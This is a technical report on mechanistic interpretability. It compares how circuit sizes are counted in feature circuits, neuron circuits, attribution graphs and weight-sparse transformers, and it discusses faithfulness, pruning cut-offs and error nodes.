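The researchers trained autoencoders for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M. Each autoencoder has 64 features for every dimension of the vector it rebuilds, or 32,768 in all. The nodes of a circuit are these features and error terms, which represent whatever the autoencoders fail to rebuild.

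The task was subject–verb agreement, in four kinds of sentence. The simplest prompts are just a subject, such as "The parents". The harder kinds put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb should be "have" to agree with "secretaries", not with the nearer noun "cars". Each prompt has a partner in which the subject changes from singular to plural or the reverse.

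A node's score estimates how much the model's preference between the two verb forms would change if the node took its value from the partner prompt. The estimate uses integrated gradients, as EAP-IG does, but interpolates in ten steps between the node's values on the two prompts instead of between token embeddings. A node stays in the circuit if the absolute value of its average score is above a threshold.

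Edges have their own threshold. An edge's score is the product of the change in the earlier node, the earlier node's effect on the later node, and the later node's effect on the output. Suppose a feature's activity is 2 higher on the partner prompt, each unit of that increase raises a later feature by 0.5, and each unit of the later feature shifts the model's preference by 0.2. The edge's score is then 2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. For an edge from one layer's residual stream to the next, the researchers subtract any influence that passes through the attention or MLP nodes in between, since other edges already account for it.

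In the final version of the paper, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) added Gemma 2 2B and compared feature circuits with neuron circuits:

| Model | Feature circuit nodes for most of the performance | Neurons for half of the performance |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 100 | 1,500 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 500 | 50,000 |

By these figures, neuron circuits have to be 15 to 100 times larger than feature circuits. Later work revised that conclusion, and the feature counts should also be interpreted with caution.

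The faithfulness test skips the first third of the model because early nodes tend to respond to specific words, and the test sentences use different words from those used to find the circuit.

Second, the circuits that the researchers drew and explained are much less faithful than the table suggests. For agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like"), they raised the node threshold until few enough nodes remained to label by hand. The resulting circuits have 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma 2 2B, each with a faithfulness of 0.21. The table's figures come from curves averaged over all four kinds of sentence. Someone who cites the 86-node circuit as an explanation of agreement should add that it recovers only about a fifth of the behaviour.

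### How much work the error nodes do

An error node counts as one node, but it is a whole vector, with 512 dimensions in Pythia-70M, whereas a feature has a single activation. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that error nodes therefore can't be fairly compared with neurons, and they also tested the circuits without error nodes. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP autoencoders did limited damage, but removing those of the residual stream autoencoders severely disrupted the model.

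*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report from an AI Safety Camp project, examines these nodes in Gemma 2 2B. The researchers replaced the residual stream's error node at the last token with its average in each of the first 24 of the model's 26 layers. Removing these 24 nodes lowered faithfulness to 0.13. Restoring the original values of 25 features per layer around layers 18 and 19 brought it back to about 0.8. The errors therefore seem to carry information that the model needs to compute those features, so a circuit made up mostly of interpretable features can still depend on a few error nodes that can't be interpreted.

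The project also found that a good average can hide many failures. One circuit of about 1,000 nodes had a mean faithfulness of 0.833 when the researchers scored each prompt separately. Some of the scores were far outside the range from 0 to 1, mostly on prompts where the model itself barely preferred the right verb. With only the prompts where the model was confident, the mean fell to 0.526. The circuit worked well on about half of these and failed almost completely on the rest. (The project chose nodes with a simpler gradient estimate than the original paper did, so this isn't an exact replication.)

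### Why neuron circuits looked so large

Marks and colleagues define "neuron" broadly in a footnote, as any coordinate of a vector inside the model, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. Their neuron circuits therefore consist of coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream. These units differ from the neurons inside an MLP, which the first section of this report described.

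The difference matters because each MLP neuron writes a whole vector to the residual stream, with 4,096 coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B. If a single neuron detects that the subject is plural, its effect can be spread over thousands of coordinates. A circuit made of coordinates then needs many units to reproduce that effect, while a circuit made of neurons needs only one.

Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the same four kinds of sentence. They used 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 others to test it. When they ranked units by integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than feature circuits.

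The researchers closed the remaining gap with a better way of ranking neurons, called RelP. It scores a neuron by multiplying two numbers:

score = change in the neuron's activation between the paired prompts × gradient of the logit difference

RelP computes the gradient on a simplified version of the model, with the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of each MLP's nonlinearity fixed at their values for the prompt. This removes most of the curvature that makes ordinary gradients unreliable.

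RelP still needs one correction because the MLPs in Llama multiply two signals together. Suppose both signals are proportional to the input and have values of 3 and 4. Their product is 12, but adding the input's effect through the first signal to its effect through the second gives 12 + 12 = 24. RelP halves the gradient at the multiplication, so the scores add up to 12. RelP uses one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in these experiments. The simplification affects only the ranking, and the faithfulness tests use the original model.

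With RelP, about 100 neurons are enough to control which verb form the model chooses, and about 200 give almost perfect faithfulness. Ablating only those 200 removes nearly all of the model's ability to do the task. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons at each token position.

This result contradicts the belief that neuron circuits must be far larger than feature circuits. The comparison favored features, because the feature circuits could include error nodes. In Gemma 2 2B, the model in which Marks and colleagues had needed 50,000 neurons, circuits of MLP neurons were also about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, and close in size to feature circuits.

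The factor of 100 is the better figure because its two counts come from the same model and the same test. Comparing 200 neurons with 50,000 does not show that neuron circuits are 250 times smaller than people thought, because the older circuits also had to account for attention outputs and the residual stream, while the newer ones leave both intact.

A small neuron circuit can also be hard to read. Arora and colleagues traced how a chat version of Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question taken from work on attribution graphs built from transcoders. After excluding 12 neurons by hand, they kept the 257 that were each responsible for at least 0.5 per cent of the total of the top five logits. They then picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's activity altered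 the model's top answer for five of the six groups. This is good evidence that those five matter, but nobody tested whether the 23 neurons could produce the answer alone, so 257 is the safer number to quote as the circuit's size.

Edge counts are also much larger than neuron counts. When the researchers pruned edges between the 1,000 neurons that scored highest for agreement, they had to keep about 100,000 edges to get above 80 per cent faithfulness.

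### Six neurons for "an"

The smallest neuron counts come from a search that doesn't begin with a task. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and recorded the five most influential MLP neurons in each layer at the last token. They linked neurons that appeared together unusually often, split the resulting network into groups they call communities, and kept those with up to 128 neurons.

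A community explains a prompt if it passes three tests, all restricted to a chosen set of layers:

- Removing the community changes the model's prediction substantially (a KL divergence of at least 0.7).
- Removing all the other MLP neurons in those layers hardly changes it (at most 0.2).
- Removing the community and the other neurons together changes it substantially, which shows that the layers matter at all.

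The third test rules out layers that contribute so little that any group of neurons would pass the second.

One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On random prompts ending in "an", removing these six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping them and removing almost all of the other 86,010 neurons in those layers gave a median of 0.053.

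| What the community does | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the word "fraction" less likely | 2 | 1 |
| Promotes words starting with a vowel after "an" | 6 | 6 |
| Copies a name from earlier in the prompt | 7 | 4 |
| Adds numbers | 8 | 2 |
| Chooses "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | 9 |
| Closes brackets | 32 | 8 |
| Multiplies numbers | 42 | 4 |

These sizes count only neurons in the layers chosen for the test, and a full community can have more in other layers. The sizes also aren't always minimal. On prompts that the "an" community explains, two of its six neurons do almost as well as all six, with an average KL divergence of 0.07 instead of 0.06. Removing any one of the six makes almost no difference. The copying community is much less redundant. Removing one of its seven neurons raises the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

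Another published count for addition in this model is larger than the eight-neuron community. Shilov and colleagues cite earlier work by Feucht and colleagues, who started from arithmetic tasks and found 28 neurons in layer 18 alone.

These communities can't be taken as typical of what the model does. They explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. They explain the contributions of at least twelve layers on 3.3 per cent. The search covers only small groups, so it can't find behaviours that need thousands of neurons. It may also have missed small groups that some of the unexplained prompts depend on.

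### What each count leaves out

Circuits counted in neurons or features can have very different parts of the model running in the background:

| Circuit | Published size | Same unit at two token positions | Also running during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, agreement in Pythia-70M | 86 nodes | Counts twice | The first third of the model |
| Arora and colleagues, agreement | About 200 neurons | Counts twice | All 1,024 attention heads |
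| Shilov and colleagues, "an" | 6 neurons | Only the last position is tested | All attention heads, the MLPs of 26 other layers and four "always on" neurons |
| Haider and colleagues, greater-than | 28 heads and 4,570 MLP neurons | Counts once | All connections between the parts that remain |

Counting a neuron separately at each token position can inflate a circuit's size. In one of Arora and colleagues' agreement circuits, neuron 12056 in layer 19, which responds to plural subjects, appears at the subject, at the preposition after it and at the noun before the verb. It counts as three nodes, although there is only one neuron to interpret. Merging positions would give a smaller count but, as with the docstring heads, could hide that the same unit does different things at different positions.

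The same paper can use both conventions. Marks and colleagues count a feature separately at each position when the prompts follow a template, as in the agreement task. When the prompts are ordinary text, they add up a feature's effects over all positions and count it once. Their circuit for a classifier that tells professors' biographies from nurses' has 67 features under the second rule. That number can't be compared with the 86 nodes in the agreement circuit, which were counted under the first rule, even though both circuits come from Pythia-70M.

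A count of neurons or features can leave out attention heads entirely. The neuron circuits for agreement don't explain how information about the subject reaches the verb, because heads move it there and every head is left running. The original IOI count leaves out the MLPs instead, so it doesn't cover the whole computation either.

Error terms raise the same problem for feature circuits. If a paper leaves all the error terms active but counts only features, its circuit will look smaller than one whose total includes error nodes, even though it explains no more of the model. Papers should therefore report the number of error nodes alongside the number of features, and the circuit's faithfulness when the error nodes are ablated.

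These choices help explain why one study of Llama 3.1 8B reports 9 neurons for choosing a verb form and another reports about 200. The 9 neurons work on one construction, at one token position and in nine layers, with the rest of the model intact. The 200 have to substitute for all the MLP neurons in the model, at every position, in sentences where the subject may be several words before the verb.

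## Attribution graphs: from millions of edges to a readable diagram

An attribution graph shows how a model processed a single prompt and why it favoured particular next tokens. Its size is easy to misquote because the same graph can have over a million edges when first computed, a few hundred nodes after pruning, and fewer than ten boxes in the final diagram.

### How the graph is built

The usual method for building attribution graphs comes from Ameisen and colleagues, who developed it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They start by replacing the model's MLPs with a transcoder, whose features are easier to interpret. Even with 10 million features, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the test prompts.

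The researchers therefore make two corrections for each prompt. They add back whatever the transcoder missed in each MLP's output. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run. The normalisation factors rescale the residual stream before it enters a layer. With both corrections, the stand-in produces exactly the original's output on that prompt. Freezing also makes every connection between two features linear, so a feature's input is the sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

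There are four types of node:

- active features, with a separate node for each token position where a feature is active
- token embeddings, one for each token in the prompt
- error nodes, which hold what the transcoder missed, one for each MLP at each position
- output nodes, for the likeliest next tokens.

The weight of an edge that starts at a feature is

edge weight = activity of the source × linear weight from source to target

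One of the paper's prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". Suppose a feature for the word "Digital" has an activity of 4, and its linear weight to a feature that promotes "D" is 0.5. The edge between them is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a token embedding contributes another 0.7 and an error node contributes −0.4, the "D" feature's total input is 2.3.

The linear weight covers every route between the two features, including routes through attention heads that copy information from one token to another. Because heads are not nodes in this graph, a single edge can stand for many paths through them, which is one reason not to compare these edge counts with those of ACDC or Edge Pruning.

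### A 20-token prompt, stage by stage

About a hundred features are active at each token position. The 18-layer model has MLPs in 17 of its layers. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe an open-source library for building these graphs, which by default includes at most ten output nodes. With that limit, a 20-token prompt gives:

| Node type | Calculation | Nodes |
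|---|---|---|
| Features | 20 × 100 | 2,000 |
| Token embeddings | 20 × 1 | 20 |
| Error nodes | 20 × 17 | 340 |
| Output nodes | up to 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 2,370 |

A feature can only feed features in later layers, at the same token position or a later one. If the features are spread evenly, about a quarter of all ordered pairs meet both conditions, which gives about a million edges between features. The other node types bring the total to roughly 1.2 million. Doubling the length of the prompt would roughly quadruple that number, so short prompts can produce the millions of edges that Ameisen and colleagues report.

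They report that pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500, which would leave about 240 nodes and 2,400 edges for this prompt. They also say that a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. These descriptions can both be true only for longer prompts, because a graph needs 5 million edges before pruning to have 10,000 left after a 500-fold cut. On the assumptions used here, that requires more than 40 tokens.

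Claude 3.5 Haiku's graphs are larger before pruning. Its biggest transcoder averages 235 active features per token, compared with 88 for the 18-layer model, so 20 tokens would give 4,700 feature nodes. Pruning away 90% of them would leave roughly 500, but this is an estimate because Ameisen and colleagues don't report the sizes of Haiku's pruned graphs. The graphs are public, according to *The Residual Stream* on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model features, so anyone could count the nodes.

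### How pruning works

Pruning ranks the nodes by how much they influence the output, directly or through other nodes:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight, then rescale each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1.
2. For each node, add up the strengths of all its paths to the output. A path's strength is the product of the rescaled weights along it. If there are several output nodes, weight them by their probabilities.
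3. Rank the nodes by this total and keep the top ones, as long as their cumulative share of the influence is no more than 80 per cent.
4. Recalculate the influences in the smaller graph. Score each remaining edge by its rescaled weight times the influence of the node it leads to, and keep the top edges that make up 98 per cent of the total score.

The second step doesn't require listing the paths. If A is the matrix of rescaled weights, the sum over paths of every length is

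B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose the output receives 3 from feature X and −1 from feature Y. Dropping the signs and dividing by the total rescales these edges to 0.75 and 0.25. X gets half its input from feature Z and half from a token, while Y gets all its input from Z. The influence of Z is then 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.625, well above Y's 0.25, even though Z has no direct edge to the output. The edge from Z to X scores 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Y's contribution to the output is negative, but it still counts as influence because the signs were dropped.

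For example, if five nodes have influence shares of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, their cumulative shares are 0.50, 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 1.00. A cut-off of 0.80 keeps two nodes, because the third would take the total to 0.85. A cut-off of 0.90 keeps three. Some later work instead keeps the smallest set that reaches the cut-off, which would be three nodes at 0.80 and four at 0.90. If there are no ties, the two rules differ by at most one node, so the choice between them hardly matters in a graph with hundreds of nodes.

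The cut-off itself matters far more. Ameisen and colleagues call their choice arbitrary, and say they set it by hand to balance keeping important paths against keeping the graph readable. They pruned the graph for another made-up acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", at four levels:

| Cut-off for nodes | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
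| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. Input from error nodes and pruned nodes counts as missing. The first 27 nodes give a completeness of 0.58, and another 209 raise it to 0.87. The count of 55 nodes for this prompt depends on the cut-off, so the two should be quoted together.

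Keeping 80 per cent of the influence also doesn't mean that a graph is 80 per cent faithful, because the influence shares are calculated without ablating the rest of the model. Ameisen and colleagues did check the influence scores by ablating features one at a time on 20 prompts, and found a Spearman correlation of 0.72 between a feature's predicted influence on a later feature and the measured effect. This supports the ranking well, but doesn't show that the surviving nodes could produce the answer alone.

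### Settings in later papers

Much of the later work uses circuit-tracer. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, uses it to build and prune graphs from them. Sharing software makes the results easier to compare, but people still choose different settings. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) uses pruning thresholds of 80 per cent for nodes and 95 per cent for edges, the same values as in the example code in Hanna and colleagues' paper. The command-line defaults documented on PyPI, in *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, are 80 and 98 per cent. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, prune the nodes twice.

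| Source | Node influence kept | Edge influence kept | Most feature nodes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 80% | 98% | No fixed number given |
| Hanna and colleagues, example code | 80% | 95% | Optional limit |
| *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* | 80% | 95% | Not given |
| PyPI, defaults | 80% | 98% | 7,500 |
| Birardi and Paulo | 80%, then 95% | 85% | 5,000 |

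The node counts from the first four rows are easier to compare than the edge counts, because those rows share a node cut-off. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studies Gemma 3 4B, doesn't fit in the table because it removes every edge below a fixed minimum weight, so the share of total influence that remains can vary from prompt to prompt. It also lists no error nodes among its node types, so its totals may cover less than those in the table.

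The last column matters for long prompts, because the number of active features grows in proportion to the length of the prompt and the software has to store a weight for every pair of nodes. A graph with 7,500 nodes already needs 56 million entries. At a hundred active features per token, a prompt would reach the 5,000-node limit after 50 tokens and the 7,500-node limit after 75. For longer prompts, the user's limit determines the size of the raw graph. Ameisen and colleagues likewise suggest building graphs for long prompts outwards from the most influential nodes and stopping at a target number of nodes.

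A graph can also be small because its transcoder was trained to use few features. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) compared this approach with pruning on GPT-2 small and found that neither worked best alone. They recommend training a transcoder to have five to ten times as many active features as the user wants in the end, then pruning the rest.

### Cross-layer, per-layer or no transcoder

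The choice of transcoder affects how many nodes the graph has before any pruning. The residual stream tends to grow as it passes through a model, so the model has to keep amplifying information that later layers need. A per-layer transcoder may represent this amplification with similar features in successive layers, each a separate node, while a cross-layer transcoder can represent it with one node because a single feature can write to all later layers.

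On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph of Ameisen and colleagues contains a path of length seven made of only Copenhagen features. In the cross-layer graph, these collapse into features in layer 1. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones, each with 10 million features.

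The cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it may misrepresent how the model works. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this. If the original model also does this, the extra nodes in the per-layer graph describe real steps.

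The two kinds of graph also differ in how much they explain. The replacement score measures the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's tokens without passing through an error node. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer graph scored 0.61 and the per-layer graph 0.37, although their completeness scores were nearly the same (0.80 and 0.78). Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally did better, even with the same number of parameters, but noted that per-layer ones weren't dramatically worse.

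Neurons can serve as nodes in place of transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did substantially worse than either kind of transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski, working with newer open models, found that with 10 to 100 active units per token, neurons had lower replacement scores than one family of per-layer transcoders and higher scores than another. In the last third of the layers, features that closely match a single neuron made up at least 40 per cent of the graph's nodes for all but one of the transcoders they tested. Neurons could therefore replace many nodes in these graphs with little change to the explanation.

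### Measured sizes in an image model

The most detailed published sizes come from image generation. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces features in FLUX.1[schnell], a model that turns noise into a picture over four steps. The model processes the text prompt and the image in separate streams that exchange information through attention. Each graph explains the input to one feature at one position and one step, so it covers only a small part of how the model generates the picture.

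The researchers measured 86 graphs, 51 for features in the image stream and 35 for features in the text stream. The table gives medians.

| Stage | Nodes, image feature | Edges, image feature | Nodes, text feature | Edges, text feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 10,356 | 1,442,714 | 4,092 | 1,302,581 |
| Positions merged | 900 | 272,805 | 1,010 | 421,750 |
| Pruned | 310 | 16,297 | 493 | 61,240 |

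The first reduction comes from merging nodes for the same feature across the image stream's 1,024 positions. Language-model graphs usually keep positions separate. Most of the nodes removed at this stage are error or input nodes repeated across positions. The procedure traces the inputs of at most 1,000 nodes per graph and keeps only those features, so more than 9,000 of the 10,356 raw nodes must be error or input nodes. The drop from 10,356 to 900 nodes makes the graph much easier to handle, but we can infer little from it about how many features the model needs.

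The pruning cut-offs are again 80 and 98 per cent, applied to each stream separately. Graphs for text features are smaller than those for image features before pruning but larger afterwards. Mazur and colleagues explain that influence in the image stream is concentrated in fewer features, so fewer are needed to reach 80 per cent. The same cut-off can therefore give very different graph sizes, even within one model. Pruning reduced the number of edges by a factor of about 89 for image features and 21 for text features, well short of the factor of 500 that Ameisen and colleagues describe.

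The limit of 1,000 also affects graph size. On 30 test features, pruned graphs averaged 317 nodes with a limit of 500 and 652 nodes with a limit of 1,500. The larger graphs predicted the effects of ablation only modestly better, with a correlation of 0.691 compared with 0.658.

The smaller image graphs also leave more unexplained. In the pruned graphs for text features, on average, other features account for 84 per cent of the quantity being explained and error nodes for 3.5 per cent. For image features, the figures are 46 and 30 per cent. Mazur and colleagues say readers should take an image graph as explaining about half of the feature's input. Someone who saw only the node counts might think the model computes image features more simply.

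### From hundreds of nodes to a diagram

A graph of several hundred nodes is still too much to take in. According to a report cited by Birardi and Paulo, an experienced person needs about two hours to read one. The last stage is therefore to pick out the interesting nodes and combine similar ones into supernodes, each drawn as one box.

In the "DAG" example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues put these features in one supernode because only the word's initial D matters for this prompt. Another supernode contains six features that promote "D", and the one for "A" in the middle of an acronym has a single feature. The researchers also tried grouping features automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

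The number of boxes in such a diagram is not the size of a circuit, because Ameisen and colleagues often leave out parts that are necessary but dull. In an arithmetic problem, for example, they might omit features that mark the prompt as mathematics. For this reason, they chose not to test whether the features in a diagram are sufficient for the answer.

Birardi and Paulo have since automated the grouping for Gemma 2 2B. A language model writes four or five variations on the original prompt, and the software records which words activate each feature. One feature seemed to respond to "is" in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the variations it was also active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the software labelled it "Say (capital)". The software then combines features with the same role and name into one supernode.

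Their graphs typically go through these stages:

| Stage | Typical size | Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Graph from the website Neuronpedia | 600–5,000 nodes | – |
| After keeping 95 per cent of the remaining influence | 200–700 features | 1,182 features |
| Features placed in supernodes | – | 458 |
| Supernodes | 30–50 | 8 |

The top of the first range equals the limit on feature nodes, so some graphs may have been larger without that limit. The Dallas prompt falls outside the typical range at both later stages that have one. It also has a handmade diagram, which groups 21 features into five supernodes (the paper's appendix says 22 features). The handmade diagram has a completeness of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30, compared with 0.83 and 0.53 for the automatic version.

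In a practical test, though, the small diagram did almost as well. Birardi and Paulo took the same question about cities in the other 49 states, suppressed the features for the original state and amplified features from the Dallas graph, to see if the model would answer "Austin":

| Features amplified | Average number per attempt | States switched to "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic supernodes | 96.5 | 40 of 49 |
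| Supernodes made by hand | 4 | 38 of 49 |
| The 100 most influential features | 100 | 6 of 49 |
| Supernodes made by hand, labels shuffled | 3.4 | 0 of 49 |

The third row gives a reason to be careful when pruning, because the features with the most influence on the output weren't the best ones for installing a particular answer. The comparison is slightly uneven, since the supernodes had seven chances per state, with different combinations of city, state and capital, while the most influential features had only one. But the shuffled version also had seven chances and never worked. The test is also better evidence of which features are enough to change an answer than of how many the model normally uses to produce it.

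The neuron-level analysis of the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B, described in the last section, had 257 neurons after pruning and 23 in the diagram. The diagrams for the two models are similar in size. But the 257 neurons can't be compared with the 1,182 features, because the neurons were selected by a minimum contribution for each one and the features by a cumulative cut-off.

### What one prompt doesn't show

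Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces", so a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly show how it adds numbers in general. For the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues list 2,931 features that are prominent across two-digit addition problems, far more than one would expect in a pruned graph of a single short sum. A count for a whole task and a count for one prompt can therefore differ widely and both be right.

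Adding up the sizes of separate graphs overstates the total, because graphs for related prompts share many nodes. Birardi and Paulo counted 203 features for the Dallas question and 210 for the same question about Oakland. Both graphs contained 148 of these features, a higher overlap than for most pairs of states. Of the shared features, 119 belonged to the same supernode in both graphs and 29 moved to a different one, often from a supernode that promotes "Austin" to one that promotes "Sacramento".

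### Missing attention, errors and inactive features

The biggest omission results from freezing attention. The graph shows what information a head carries from one token to another, but not why the head attends to that token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The graph shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs "Sally" because the word appeared earlier, but it leaves out the important step, in which heads locate the word that came after the previous "Aunt".

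The same problem arose with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph linked the answer "B" to features on the token after "B" in the list of options, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A graph may therefore be small because most of the computation happens in the attention patterns, which the researchers froze. In the IOI task, for instance, the S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, so an attribution graph would miss their main contribution.

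The most direct way of adding attention to the graphs would make them much larger. How strongly a head attends to a token depends on pairs of features, one at each of the two positions. If each position has 100 active features, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for one pair of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues warn of this quadratic growth and suggest that learning features for attention layers might help control it.

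Hanna and colleagues cite a 2025 follow-up, *Tracing Attention Computation* by Kamath and colleagues, which uses sparse autoencoders to include attention in the graphs, but they give no sizes for the resulting graphs. Lindsey and colleagues noted the same year that nobody had yet reproduced an extension of this kind on open models. The sizes in this section therefore all exclude the computation that determines where the model attends, and we can't use them to estimate how much larger a full explanation would be.

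Error nodes hide a different part of the computation. They feed later nodes but have no inputs, so tracing stops at them. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Haiku's largest transcoder has a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model's, so its graphs leave more of the computation unexplained. A worse transcoder can also make a graph look simpler, since one error node may replace a long chain of features.

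The graphs also leave out features that are inactive on the prompt, even when their inactivity explains the answer. For example, Haiku has features for declining to answer, which other features suppress when a name is familiar. If other features wrongly suppress them for an unfamiliar name and Haiku makes up an answer, the graph is missing part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues can add inactive features by hand, but they first have to guess which of the millions matter.

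## Circuits in models built or trained to be sparse

Nobody knows the true size of a circuit in GPT-2 small or Claude 3.5 Haiku, so researchers can't check whether a count for either model is right. To get around this, they can build a model from a known program or train one under constraints that keep its circuits small enough to read in full.

### Compiled models: 10 edges and 15 edges

Conmy and colleagues used two models compiled with Tracr. The first, described earlier, calculates the share of letters that are "x", and its correct circuit has 10 edges. The second reverses a list, and its correct circuit has 15 edges.

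These small counts are a large share of the model. The proportion model has two layers with one head each. Its full graph has 23 edges by the usual formula, or 29 if each head's three internal edges are counted, so the circuit is 43 or 34 per cent of the graph. A circuit with 97 per cent sparsity would be unremarkable in GPT-2 small, but here it would have less than one edge.

Conmy and colleagues scored how well three search methods separated the correct edges from the rest. A perfect score is 1, and a random ranking scores about 0.5.

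| Method | Proportion, corrupted values | Proportion, zeros | Reversal, corrupted values | Reversal, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 1.000 |
| Subnetwork probing (learns a mask over the model's parts) | 0.525 | 0.829 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| Head importance scoring (ranks parts by a gradient estimate) | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.577 |

With zero ablation, ACDC found the correct circuits at any threshold above zero. In the test by Miller and colleagues described earlier, the poor scores with corrupted values largely disappeared when the reference circuits left out connections that carry only token positions. Miller and colleagues also made the other two methods ablate edges instead of nodes in that test.

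Bhaskar and colleagues also recovered both circuits perfectly with Edge Pruning, using zero ablation. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) searched for circuits at the level of single neurons. Its mask-training method recovered every neuron in compiled models that copy, reverse or swap the items in a list. A fourth model, meant to echo its input, was right only 42 per cent of the time, and its circuit reproduced that accuracy.

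Matching these results is a minimum requirement for a search method. The largest of the four models in *Circuit Compositions* has a residual stream with 74 dimensions, and each model performs only one task. ACDC passes the Tracr test with zero ablation, but it returned between 34 and 258 edges for the docstring task.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until about one in a thousand was nonzero in their sparsest models. With so few connections, a neuron can't easily spread a concept over many dimensions of the residual stream.

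The nodes are much smaller than heads and MLPs. A node is one neuron, one attention channel (a single number in a head's query, key or value vector), or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a single dimension of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one dimension and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

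Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss:

1. Give every node a mask that is either on or off, the same for all prompts and token positions.
2. Replace the output of each node that is off with its average over the training data.
3. Train the masks to reduce the loss on the task and the number of nodes at the same time.
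4. Adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent.

They repeated the search up to 256 times for each model and task to tune its settings. They also rescaled the circuit's final logits because pruned models were often over- or underconfident, but they weren't sure this step is justified in general.

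Using averages rather than corrupted values affected what the circuits contained. In one task, the model must track whether a variable is a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so corrupted values would leave the name intact, and the search would miss the part of the circuit that copies it. Early experiments with corrupted values gave better scores but less satisfying circuits.

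Their main measure of size is the geometric mean of the number of edges across the 20 tasks, which gives a few very large circuits less influence than an ordinary average would. For circuits of 10, 100 and 1,000 edges, for example, the geometric mean is 100 and the ordinary average is 370. Circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on its training data.

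Some of that gap arises because each nonzero weight counts as an edge. If a circuit keeps ten inputs and ten neurons, a dense model has 100 edges between them, while a sparse model with the same 20 nodes might have 15. A replication that counts nodes instead, described below, still found smaller circuits in sparse models on most tasks, so the definition of an edge can't explain the whole gap.

### Closing a string with nine weights

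The best-known of these circuits decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP read the opening mark. One signals that there is a quotation mark of either kind. The other signals which kind, with a positive value for double and a negative value for single.
2. A head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
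3. The head copies the second signal to the last token, where its sign determines which closing mark gets the higher logit.

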